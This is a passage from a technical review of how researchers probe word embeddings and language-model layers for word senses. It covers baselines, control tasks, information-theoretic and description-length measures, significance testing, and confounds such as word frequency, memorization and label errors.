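Some of the gain comes simply from which words are nearby. Zhao and colleagues gave every token a random vector and represented each occurrence by the average of the random vectors in its sentence. The probes scored 0.630 on these averages, compared with 0.267 on one random vector per word. The random vectors contain no meaning, so the probes must have learned which neighbouring words go with which class. Averages of BERT's own static vectors scored 0.670, and averages of fastText vectors 0.707. BERT's last layer scored 0.16 higher than the average of its static vectors, which is a better estimate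 of what its layers contribute beyond the presence of certain words nearby. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. When probes had to detect concepts in a text, the static vector of the text's last token was nearly useless, but the average of all the text's static vectors gave 87 percent accuracy for the concept of ambition.

Another check varied how much of the sentence BERT received. When it received only the word, probes on all twelve layers did similarly badly, so the improvement in later layers depends on context, not just on further processing of the word's own vector. Two to four words on each side gave most of the gain. In a sentence saying that the Azande speak Zande, the probes failed to identify "Zande" as a language from the word alone, but succeeded when BERT also received two words on each side, including "speak".

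The averaged vectors beat the individual occurrences in the first six layers and fell only 0.025 behind in the last. One reason is that a single sentence can be uninformative, whereas an average draws on many. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence that mentions only that an actor had been in "Goodfellas", from which the probes failed to recognise a film. They suggest that BERT's strength may come more from how well it learns word representations than from fitting them to each context. The averages are more relevant to what a static vector can encode, since they show that a single vector per word can hold much more class information than BERT's own input table does.

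### Ambiguous words in newer models

Later layers do not always separate senses better. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each layer of Gemma-12B with linear probes for the 1,000 most frequent senses in the hand-labelled SemCor corpus. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the second half, but the late layers did no better than the early ones. The paper's explanation is that a token's vector in the higher layers increasingly represents the whole text and loses detail about the individual word. The choice of senses may also favour the early layers, because a frequent sense is often its word's dominant sense, so a probe can often guess the sense from the word alone.

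Other researchers have looked for senses with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each internal vector from a few learned directions, called features, much as sparse coding does for static word vectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features separate the meanings of a word in GPT-2 small, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has two different meanings, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. They checked whether the feature that responded most strongly to the word was the same in both sentences when the meaning was the same, and different when the meaning was different.

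The features separated different meanings more often in deeper layers. Within a layer, features from the output of self-attention did so more often than features from the other components, as one would expect if attention brings in the context. Larger sets of features also helped, up to a point. Two newer types of autoencoder, designed to rebuild vectors more accurately from fewer features, did worse on this test than the standard type.

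The result for deeper layers is based on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs in which the strongest feature also differs. An autoencoder whose strongest feature changed with every sentence, regardless of meaning, would have perfect specificity. If deeper layers represent more of the surrounding text, as the Gemma results suggest, the strongest feature could change for that reason alone. Also reporting each layer's recall, the share of same-meaning pairs in which the strongest feature stays the same, would show whether the deeper features follow the word's sense.

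## What a probe's accuracy measures

The probing studies report accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and AUC. None of these numbers means much without a reference point, and the simplest is the score of a rule that ignores the vectors. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test words, or 2 percent, name foods. A trained probe finds 160 of them and wrongly accepts 490 of the 9,800 other words:

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
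|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 98.0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always yes | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Trained probe | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.875 |

The trained probe makes 530 mistakes and the rule "always no" makes only 200, so the rule has higher accuracy even though it is useless and the probe is useful. F1 and balanced accuracy are both higher for the probe. F1 favors the probe because it ignores correct rejections, which account for the rule's high accuracy.

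F1 still depends on the size of the class. If half of the words were foods and the probe made errors at the same rates, its F1 would be 0.86 instead of 0.38. The F1 of the rule "always yes" would also rise, from 0.04 to 0.67, because it equals $2p/(1+p)$ for a class with share $p$. F1 scores for a rare class and a common class can therefore be compared only alongside the "always yes" score for each class. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.875, so it can hide the many false positives of a probe for a rare class.

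Belinkov describes how some researchers set a more demanding floor by training the same classifier on simpler vectors or on vectors from a randomised model, while others estimate a ceiling from human performance or from a system trained directly on the task. In WIKI-PSE, the neural probe scores 0.797 on structured skip-gram vectors, between 0.273 for random guessing and 0.842 for uniform sums. The uniform sum is a more realistic ceiling than a perfect 1 because it is scored with the same probe, labels and test words.

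### Control tasks

A probe can beat these baselines even if much of its score comes from its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this, using part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a contextual model from 2018. Its control task assigns one of the 45 tags at random to each word in the vocabulary and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Since the tags have no connection with grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

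Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, one layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural, one layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

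On 10,000 words of text, the large neural probe gets 10 more real tags and 2,160 more random tags right than the linear probe does. Its extra capacity therefore went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

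Selectivity can also change which vectors look better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2 percent) than on the second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe on both the grammatical task and the control task, so the higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the first layer represents grammar better.

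Other researchers dispute the reasoning behind control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that people also memorise much of what they know about words, so a measure that penalises memorising favours the wrong probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the probed model can also make individual words easy to recognise.

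### Random labels and held-out words

Hewitt and Liang's probes read running text, in which most test words had already occurred in training. They note that this sets the ceiling for the control task. If $s$ is the share of test items whose word occurred in training, and $m$ is the share of the most common label, the best strategy is to look up the known words and guess the most common label for the rest. Its accuracy is

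$$s+(1-s)\,m$$

With $s=0.95$ and $m=0.15$, that is about 96 percent. In a sense probe on static embeddings, each word has one vector and the test words are absent from the training set, so $s=0$. The training words then give no information about the random label of a new word, and the best possible strategy is to guess the most common label.

Under balanced accuracy, every probe scores about 0.5 on a control with random labels, so selectivity is just the real score minus a constant. Under plain accuracy, selectivity can favour a probe that has memorised its training words. Such a probe may answer "yes" for a random 2 percent of new words. If 2 percent of the random labels are "yes", it then scores about 96.1 percent on the control, while a probe that learns to always answer "no" scores 98 percent. Subtracting the control scores raises the memorising probe's selectivity by 1.9 points relative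 to the other probe.

Memorising is therefore a smaller danger for these probes than cues that training and test words share, such as word frequency or a category that happens to go with the label. The exception is when a word's variants fall on both sides of the split, as "dog" and "Dog" did in one of the tests by He and colleagues. Random labels for individual words cannot expose shared cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, but a food probe tested on held-out words would also be highly selective if it had only learned to spot words from recipes.

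A more useful control gives random labels to groups of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes on a language model's internal states as it writes out its reasoning. Success is more common at early positions in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average for the two models.

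The same design would work for words. The researcher could give every bird one random label, every vehicle another, and so on. A probe that recognises the groups would then label held-out birds correctly. Comparing its accuracy on these control labels with its accuracy on the real ones would show how well the probe can do from group membership alone. The control labels should occur in the same proportions as the real ones, as in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021), where a label carried by 4 of 100 training items has a 0.04 probability of being assigned to any word.

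### Linear or neural probes

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that a neural probe scored higher than linear probes on WIKI-PSE, and concluded that linear probes are insufficient for semantic probing. Several studies reviewed by Belinkov take the opposing view that a complex probe may learn distinctions that are not readily available in the vectors.

The gap of 0.037 with structured skip-gram vectors is too large to be sampling error, which is only about 0.002 for either score because the test set has 77,706 correct labels. It is less clear that the shape of the boundary causes the gap. Logistic regression normally assigns a class only when it estimates a probability above one half, which it rarely does for a rare class. Lowering that cut-off for each class might raise its F1 while keeping the boundary flat. A measure based only on how the classifiers rank the words, such as AUC, would show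 how much of the gap remains without a cut-off.

The weighted-average theory also gives a good reason to expect curved boundaries to help. Under this theory, a word with a food sense and another sense lies between the food cluster and the cluster for the other sense. A flat boundary has the same orientation for all such words, but a curved one can run close to the company names in one region and close to the place names in another, so it can accept words with a smaller food share. The neural probe would then be using a shift in the vector that comes from the food contexts.

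Memorised training words don't help a probe classify held-out words, so memorisation is a weak objection to using a strong probe. A more serious objection is that the probe could learn the task by inferring one class from others. Many surnames, for example, are also the names of towns and companies. A neural probe could learn that a name with strong signs of both person and location is usually an organization too, and label it an organization even when the company contexts have left no detectable trace in the vector. A linear probe can add the two signs but cannot respond specifically to their combination.

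Hewitt and Liang suspected a similar effect in their tagging probes. The neural probe often labeled singular names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. They suggest that it had combined evidence that a word is plural with evidence that it is a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so a few odd errors are a poor reason to prefer the weaker one.

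WIKI-PSE could be used to test whether a probe reads a sense from the embedding or infers it from the word's other senses. The test would use names that refer to both persons and locations in the corpus but never to organizations. If the neural probe wrongly labels more of these names as organizations than logistic regression does, some of its advantage comes from inference. The published breakdown by sense dominance covers only the neural probe, so it does not show which senses account for that probe's extra correct answers.

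The neural probe's lead nearly vanished with a smaller and somewhat different training set of 13,000 words. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data, and a distinction that appears only after tens of thousands of examples is at least hard to extract. The neural probe is better for detecting whether the embeddings contain any trace of a sense, while the linear probe is better for testing whether that trace is simple.

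### Probing as an estimate of information

Pimentel and colleagues give the case for strong probes a mathematical form. Let $T$ be the label and $R$ the vector. The entropy $H(T)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the vector, and $H(T\mid R)$ how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but any probe gives an upper limit for it. The limit is the probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Hence

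$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

For a class that contains 2 percent of the words, the entropy $H(T)$ is about 0.141 bits per word. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.090 bits on held-out words and a neural probe has 0.070, the linear probe shows that the vectors carry at least 0.051 bits of information about the class, and the neural probe shows that they carry at least 0.071. Both bounds hold, but the second is closer to the true amount. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or the vectors encode the property.

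For static embeddings, however, this argument gives the same result whenever every word has a different vector. The vector then identifies the word, and in a dataset like WIKI-PSE the word determines the label. A perfect probe could look up the answer for each word, so the mutual information is the full 0.141 bits, even for a table of random vectors, on which real probes perform no better than guessing. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for contextual models, where BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about a word's grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the vectors, and that research should concentrate on how easily a probe can extract a property.

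Their experiments show the same difficulty. They measured the gain of multilingual BERT over static fastText vectors in predicting parts of speech. In English the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16. The static vectors therefore removed most of the uncertainty, although many test words also occurred in the training text. In Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, since BERT's vector also identifies the word, so the estimate must partly reflect how hard the probes were to train. For word senses, a useful definition of "encode" has to include that difficulty and should be based on what a probe can learn from some words and apply to others.

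### Code length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the list of word vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label of word $i$ the probability $p(y_i\mid x_i)$, the labels cost

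$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Sending a label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gives it probability 0.9, 1 bit if the probability is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

One solution, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With blocks ending at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$ and $q_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the length is

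$$L=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Take 800 words with yes-or-no labels and two embeddings, A and B. After training on all 800 words, a probe on either embedding gets 95 percent of a separate test set right. The probe on A learns quickly and the probe on B slowly:

| Block | Trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total, A | Total, B |
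|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Words 101–200 | 100 words | 0.40 | 0.95 | 40 | 95 |
| Words 201–400 | 200 words | 0.30 | 0.80 | 60 | 160 |
| Words 401–800 | 400 words | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 | 200 |
| All | | | | 300 | 555 |

The accuracies are equal, but encoding the labels takes 300 bits with A and 555 with B, so the property is easier to extract from A. Without any vectors, the labels take 800 bits.

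The other solution, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly, at a lower cost for weights that need little precision. Its length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\bar C(\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the one that training arrives at, and $\bar C(\beta)$ is what the labels cost on average with weights drawn from $\beta$. The KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. A complicated probe has to move further, so it costs more bits.

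Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with both codes. Their result for ELMo's lowest layer is the most relevant here because that layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The probe got 93.7 percent of the real tags right and 96.3 percent of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 and 302. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. Accuracy was also less stable than code length between training runs, and which of ELMo's upper two layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed.

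The online code has a further advantage for sense probes, because Alice always encodes the labels of words that the probe has not yet seen, but it needs a suitable baseline. In WIKI-PSE, 480 of the 44,250 test words belong to the food class. Sending a yes or no for each word at one bit per word takes 44,250 bits, but a code that uses only the class share takes about 3,800. Compared with one bit per word, an embedding with a code length of 3,800 bits would seem to compress the labels more than elevenfold, even though it added nothing to the class share. With the class-share code as the baseline, code lengths could help to settle the dispute over probe strength. If the neural probe's advantage depends on many thousands of training words, it will need more bits in the early blocks, when it has trained on few words.

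### Testing a score against chance

A score can exceed its floor by luck, especially if a class has few words. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Scoring on held-out examples removes that illusion, but a small test set still leaves room for chance. The usual remedy is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure many times and counts how often the shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. This is the best use of random labels in sense probing. If $B$ shuffles give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real score is $T$, the p-value is

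$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If two of 100 shuffles match the real score, $\hat p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. A study that tests 34 classes needs a stricter threshold, 0.05/34, or about 0.0015. A p-value that small requires at least 679 shuffles.

Choosing the best of several probes also inflates the result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether language models answered medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to the expected 0.5. For the best layer, the averages lay between 0.54 and 0.58, and one result reached 0.622. A researcher who reports the best layer, or the best of several list sizes, has to compare it with the best result from shuffled labels, chosen in the same way.

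Results from repeated splits of the same data are not independent, because the splits overlap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that cross-validation widens the spread of scores expected by chance, so a standard formula makes too many probes appear significant. The paper measures the actual spread by running the full procedure on noise. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, address the same problem for predicting a text's numerical rating from the average of its static word embeddings. They split the data in half $J$ times, train on one half, and correlate predictions with ratings on the other. Treating the splits as independent makes the variance of the average correlation proportional to $1/J$. Their test uses $1/J+1$ instead, which makes the standard error about 4.6 times larger for 20 splits. They recommend this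 shortcut only for at least 25 texts whose vectors vary in several directions, and an exact permutation test otherwise.

These tests matter little for the overall WIKI-PSE scores, which rest on tens of thousands of words, but a great deal for property norms, where some features have only five positive examples. A statistically significant result can also be too small to be interesting. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) therefore requires a probe to beat shuffled labels after correcting for multiple tests and to show an effect of at least 5 percent.

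Shuffled labels are only one possible null, and a model with random weights is another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews clearly better than guessing, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer.

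In another test, the token embeddings of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the geographic coordinates of places. Most of what a probe finds in higher layers may therefore come from the static embeddings below them. For a probe of static embeddings, random vectors are a weak baseline, because a probe cannot generalize from unrelated vectors to new words. A stronger baseline for a sense probe uses vectors that encode only a suspected cue, such as spelling or frequency.

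### What a high score, a low score and a gain show

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probing results as evidence of the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. A high score on held-out words, well above the floor for the class share, supports only the narrower conclusion that the vectors contain some regularity that correlates with the label and carries over from the training words to new ones. That regularity may be the sense or something that usually accompanies it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki stress that passing a significance test does not show which of the two it is. Passing the test also does not show that a system built on the vectors uses the information.

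A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the probe may be too simple, the cut-off badly placed, the labels wrong or the positive examples too few. It becomes informative when the same probe succeeds on comparable vectors known to contain the property. In WIKI-PSE, the neural probe found many of the rarer senses in uniform sums that it missed in ordinary word vectors, so the classifier and the labels are unlikely to explain the misses.

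A gain over a baseline shows that the vectors predict the label better than the baseline does, but not how much they add to it. *Conditional probing* (2021) separates the two. Suppose that word frequency alone provides 0.1 bits about whether a word is ambiguous and the word vector alone provides 0.3, a gain of 0.2 bits. The vector adds 0.2 bits to frequency if it already contains everything that frequency reveals, and the full 0.3 if the two carry entirely separate information. To measure what the vector adds, a researcher compares a probe trained on frequency alone with one trained on frequency and the vector together. In their ambiguity test, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared frequency with word vectors but report no probe that received both.

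## Confounds that make a probe succeed or fail

A probe can score well without detecting the sense, by predicting the label from something that accompanies it, such as the word's frequency. It can also score poorly even though the vector encodes the sense, either because the probe misses it or because faulty labels make correct answers count as wrong. Both errors can occur in one experiment and partly cancel out, so an unremarkable score does not rule out either.

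### Vectors encode word frequency

*Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) trained a logistic regression to classify words as frequent or rare from their vectors. It tested six kinds of 50-dimensional embedding, with cutoffs between rare and frequent ranging from 100 to 50,000 occurrences. Rare words often have shorter vectors, so all vectors were first scaled to the same length. The classifier still did better than guessing with every embedding. With GloVe and TSCCA, a method based on matrix statistics, it was almost 100 percent correct for cutoffs up to 1,000 occurrences.

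CBOW vectors encoded far less about word frequency than GloVe vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text, so the difference must come from the training methods. Beekhuizen and colleagues likewise found that GloVe similarities follow word frequency much more closely than word2vec similarities do.

In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in word2vec vectors trained on news and in the word vectors of a translation model. They counted all but the most frequent 20 percent of the vocabulary as rare. More than 90 percent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were rare, compared with the 80 percent expected if neighbours were chosen at random. The pattern is clearer in individual cases. In one of the tables, "Beijing" was only the 30,938th nearest word to "Peking".

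Gong and colleagues suggest that training updates popular words more often, so their vectors move about twice as far from their starting points near zero as those of rare words. This explains differences in length better than differences in direction, which Schnabel and colleagues' classifier could still detect after the vectors were scaled.

If the positive and negative examples differ in frequency, a probe can exploit that difference. Suppose 80 percent of the company names in a balanced list occur more than 1,000 times, but only 30 percent of the other words do. A probe that labels a word "company" only when it occurs more than 1,000 times is right 75 percent of the time without any information about companies.

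Ambiguity makes this worse, because frequent words tend to have more meanings. Zipf reported this in 1945, and *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018) notes that later work confirmed it in several languages. The relationship is a power law, so if its exponent were 0.5, for example, a word 100 times as frequent as another would have ten times as many meanings. *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity* (Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) restates the law using the diversity of a word's contexts instead of its number of meanings.

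Frequency is a confound when a probe predicts whether a word is ambiguous, because frequent words are ambiguous more often. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore compared their probe with a frequency baseline. Frequency can also help a probe for a single class. Ambiguous words in WIKI-PSE have about 2.5 classes on average and the others have one, so an ambiguous word is about 2.5 times as likely to belong to a class chosen at random. A probe that detects frequency can therefore raise its estimate for frequent words, whatever the class.

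Researchers can check whether a probe relies on word frequency by choosing negative examples with the same frequencies as the positive ones. They can also retrain the embedding so that it encodes less about frequency. Gong and colleagues did this by training a classifier to tell rare words from popular ones and adjusting the vectors to make it fail. Their vectors agreed better with human similarity ratings, especially for rare words, where the correlation rose from 0.527 to 0.581. A sense probe that kept its score on such vectors would be unlikely to depend on frequency.

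### Lexical memorization

A classifier can also learn which words are typical of a label instead of learning the relation the researchers want to test. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, call this lexical memorization. They studied classifiers that receive the vectors of two words and decide whether the first implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal". If "animal" is the second word in many positive training pairs, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal".

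One study tested for memorization on five datasets of word pairs. It used classifiers that received only the identity of the second word, with no vector, so they could succeed only by memorizing. On the largest dataset, which has 14,547 pairs, these classifiers had an F1 of 0.960, and adding word vectors brought no improvement. On the other four, adding vectors raised F1 by 0.07 to 0.16.

Next, they used a lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words. The best F1 on the largest dataset fell to 0.665, although the split also removed about half of the pairs. A classifier that received only the second word's vector scored 0.637 there, and on four of the five datasets it came within 0.05 of the best classifier. On two datasets, the cosine between the two words' vectors beat every trained classifier.

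Finally, they recombined words from correct test pairs into wrong ones, such as "banana" with "animal". The classifiers accepted wrong pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted correct ones. A classifier that found 80 percent of the correct pairs would thus accept about 75 percent of the wrong ones.

The arithmetic of a linear classifier explains this result. If $x$ and $y$ are the two word vectors, the score is

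$$s(x,y)=a\cdot x+b\cdot y+c$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned weights and $c$ is the intercept. Changing $y$ from "fruit" to "animal" changes the score by the same amount whatever $x$ is. If the change favours "animal" for "cat", it favours "animal" equally for "banana". Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity between the two words, which lowered the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618 but improved F1 only slightly.

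Most sense probes receive one word, so they have no second word to memorize. A single probe trained on pairs of a word and a class would bring the problem back. In WIKI-PSE, it could learn that person, location, organization and art are usually right, since these four classes account for most of the test labels. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoided this by training a separate probe for each class.

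Holding out words only partly solves the problem. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) repeated the lexical split with larger training sets, and the classifiers lost much less accuracy than Levy and colleagues had found. The paper attributes this to classifiers learning which regions of the space contain typical category words. A classifier trained on "device" can then accept "appliance", which was not in the training set. A sense probe can use regions in the same way, and it is relying on the category shortcut if the region corresponds to something other than the sense.

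The words used to tune a classifier can also affect the result. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) found that these words need to be separate from the training words. If they overlap, tuning favours settings that lead the classifier to memorize, and it then does worse on new words.

A probe's performance depends on its negative examples even when the training and test sets share no words. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) trained classifiers to recognise relations between words, then added random word pairs to the test set, up to five times its original size. Precision fell quickly unless the training set also contained random pairs as negative examples. WIKI-PSE's probes have a similar limitation because they are trained and tested only on labelled nouns and names. A food probe that works well on those words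 might label many verbs and adjectives as food if run on the whole vocabulary.

### Labels that mark correct answers wrong

Errors in the sense labels can lower a probe's score even when the vectors and the probe stay the same. Suppose 100 test words have a food sense, and a probe finds 80 of them and accepts no other word. Its F1 is 0.89. If the labels omit 20 of the 100 words, 16 that the probe found and 4 that it missed, only 64 of its 80 answers count as correct, and F1 falls to 0.80. If the labels also wrongly assign a food sense to ten other words, which the probe rejects, F1 falls to 0.75.

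Missing labels also distort training, because they turn ambiguous words into negative examples. If "turkey" is labeled only as a country, a food probe is trained to reject its vector, including the part that comes from recipes. If many negative examples have a food share of 0.3, the probe learns to reject other words with that share too, even correctly labeled ones. Researchers can find mislabeled words by reading the negative examples with the highest scores, or by having people judge them, as Sommerauer and Fokkens did for properties.

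WIKI-PSE takes its labels from Wikipedia links and Freebase entries, so mistakes in the database or in the translation to classes become label errors. A word receives a class if even one link supports it. If one of a word's 200 linked mentions has the class event, event counts as much in recall as a class with 199 mentions. The probe will almost certainly miss it, whether it is a rare sense or an error. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues could check how much this matters by rescoring the probes without labels that rest on fewer than, say, five mentions.

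Counting only linked mentions creates a different distortion, because editors usually link a term at its first mention in an article and leave many everyday words unlinked. Suppose that Wikipedia uses a word equally often for a company and a fruit, but editors link one company mention in ten and one fruit mention in a hundred. The fruit sense then makes up 9 percent of the linked mentions, far below the share of about 30 percent at which recall drops, so the probe will probably miss it. The vector of "@apple@" would really lack the sense, since Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it only on linked mentions, but this doesn't show that an embedding trained on all mentions would lose it too.

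Links also over-represent names, so a good score is weak evidence about ambiguous common nouns. The researchers oversampled ambiguous words. This gives difficult words more weight than a random sample would, but it makes the test better suited to finding missed senses.

The 34 classes are too broad to distinguish senses that fall within the same class. "Georgia" the country and "Georgia" the US state are both locations, so a location probe that accepts "Georgia" does not show that the vector represents both. In the ambiguity test, a name that referred only to two towns would count as unambiguous, and a probe that detected both senses would be marked wrong. Relabelling a sample of words with finer classes, such as country and state, would show how often the broad classes merge distinct senses.

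### Few examples, unsuitable penalties and missing contexts

A probe can fail because it was trained on too few positive examples. Its score is also imprecise when there are only a few test words. If a probe finds six of ten foods, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. To check whether the training set was too small, researchers can train on increasing numbers of examples and see whether the score is still rising. They can also train the probe on an easier class with equally few examples, as Sommerauer did with words for women.

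Lucy and Gauthier used regularization, which penalizes large weights, to stop their probes from memorizing a few positive examples. Too strong a penalty can also make a probe fail, because it shrinks the weights towards zero and the probe gives every word roughly the same probability, close to the class's share of the training words. If only 1 percent of those words are foods, the probe labels every word as not a food and its F1 is zero, even if it still ranks foods above other words. A ranking measure such as AUC would reveal this.

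The penalty's effect also depends on the length of the vectors. If all vectors become half as long, a linear probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions, and a penalty on squared weights becomes four times as large. The same penalty strength can therefore penalise one embedding more than another.

In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second ambiguity test, on text labelled with WordNet's supersenses, scaling all vectors to length one lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 72.3 to 70.1 percent. The neural probe lost only 0.6 points, and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which does not use vector length, lost nothing. Scaling removes information that length carries, such as word frequency, and also changes the effect of the regularization penalty, so either may explain the drops. Repeating the test with several penalty strengths would separate the two causes.

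Choosing a penalty does not guarantee that a model will work on new words. *HyperLex* (2016) tested regression models on people's ratings of how strongly one word is a kind of another. When the training and test words did not overlap, almost all the models without a penalty, and many with one, did no better than methods that needed no training.

A sense may also be nearly absent from the embedding's training corpus. In a corpus of parliamentary debates, "bat" might never refer to the animal. A probe that finds no animal sense in the vector is then correct, and its result shouldn't be blamed on the embedding method. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting how often the sense occurs in the corpus or, if the corpus has no sense labels, by labelling a random sample of the word's occurrences.

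### How the embedding was trained

The same probe can get different scores on the same task and words because the embeddings depend on several choices made before probing.

The first confound is the width of the context window. Xue and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with windows of one and five words and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings. With 100 dimensions and one vector per word, the narrow window did better on SimVerb-3500, a test of verb similarity (0.270 to 0.229), and the wide window did better on MEN, which measures relatedness (0.740 to 0.727). These tests don't use probes, but window width could affect probes too. Wide windows tend to bring words on the same topic closer together, so a food probe might be more likely to classify "oven" or "restaurant" as food.

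The number of dimensions can change which classifier performs best. On WIKI-PSE's skip-gram word vectors, nearest neighbours beat logistic regression at 100 dimensions but did worse at 400. A study that used only the 100-dimensional vectors would have found that copying labels from neighbours works better than a linear boundary.

A word's nearest neighbours can change with the random starting point of training alone. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained word2vec three times on arts articles from *The New York Times*, changing only the random starting point. On average, two of the embeddings shared only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". Across more than 2,500 words and several corpora, neighbours were more stable between embeddings from the same subject area than between embeddings from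 different areas, and GloVe was the most stable method.

Their largest corpus had about 61 million words, a ninth of WIKI-PSE's text, but more text does not remove the problem. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, compared embeddings from two copies of Wikipedia, each with about 4.5 billion words, collected a year apart. They trained the same classifiers on both and counted how many predictions changed. In one case, adding 1 percent more text to the embedding's training data changed 15 percent of a sentiment classifier's predictions. Larger vectors generally reduced these changes, though the benefit levelled off.

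Two probes can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree on 15 percent of words, if each is right in half of those cases. One may detect the food sense of "apple" while the other misses it. Conclusions about single words therefore need several embeddings trained from different starting points, with a new probe trained on each.

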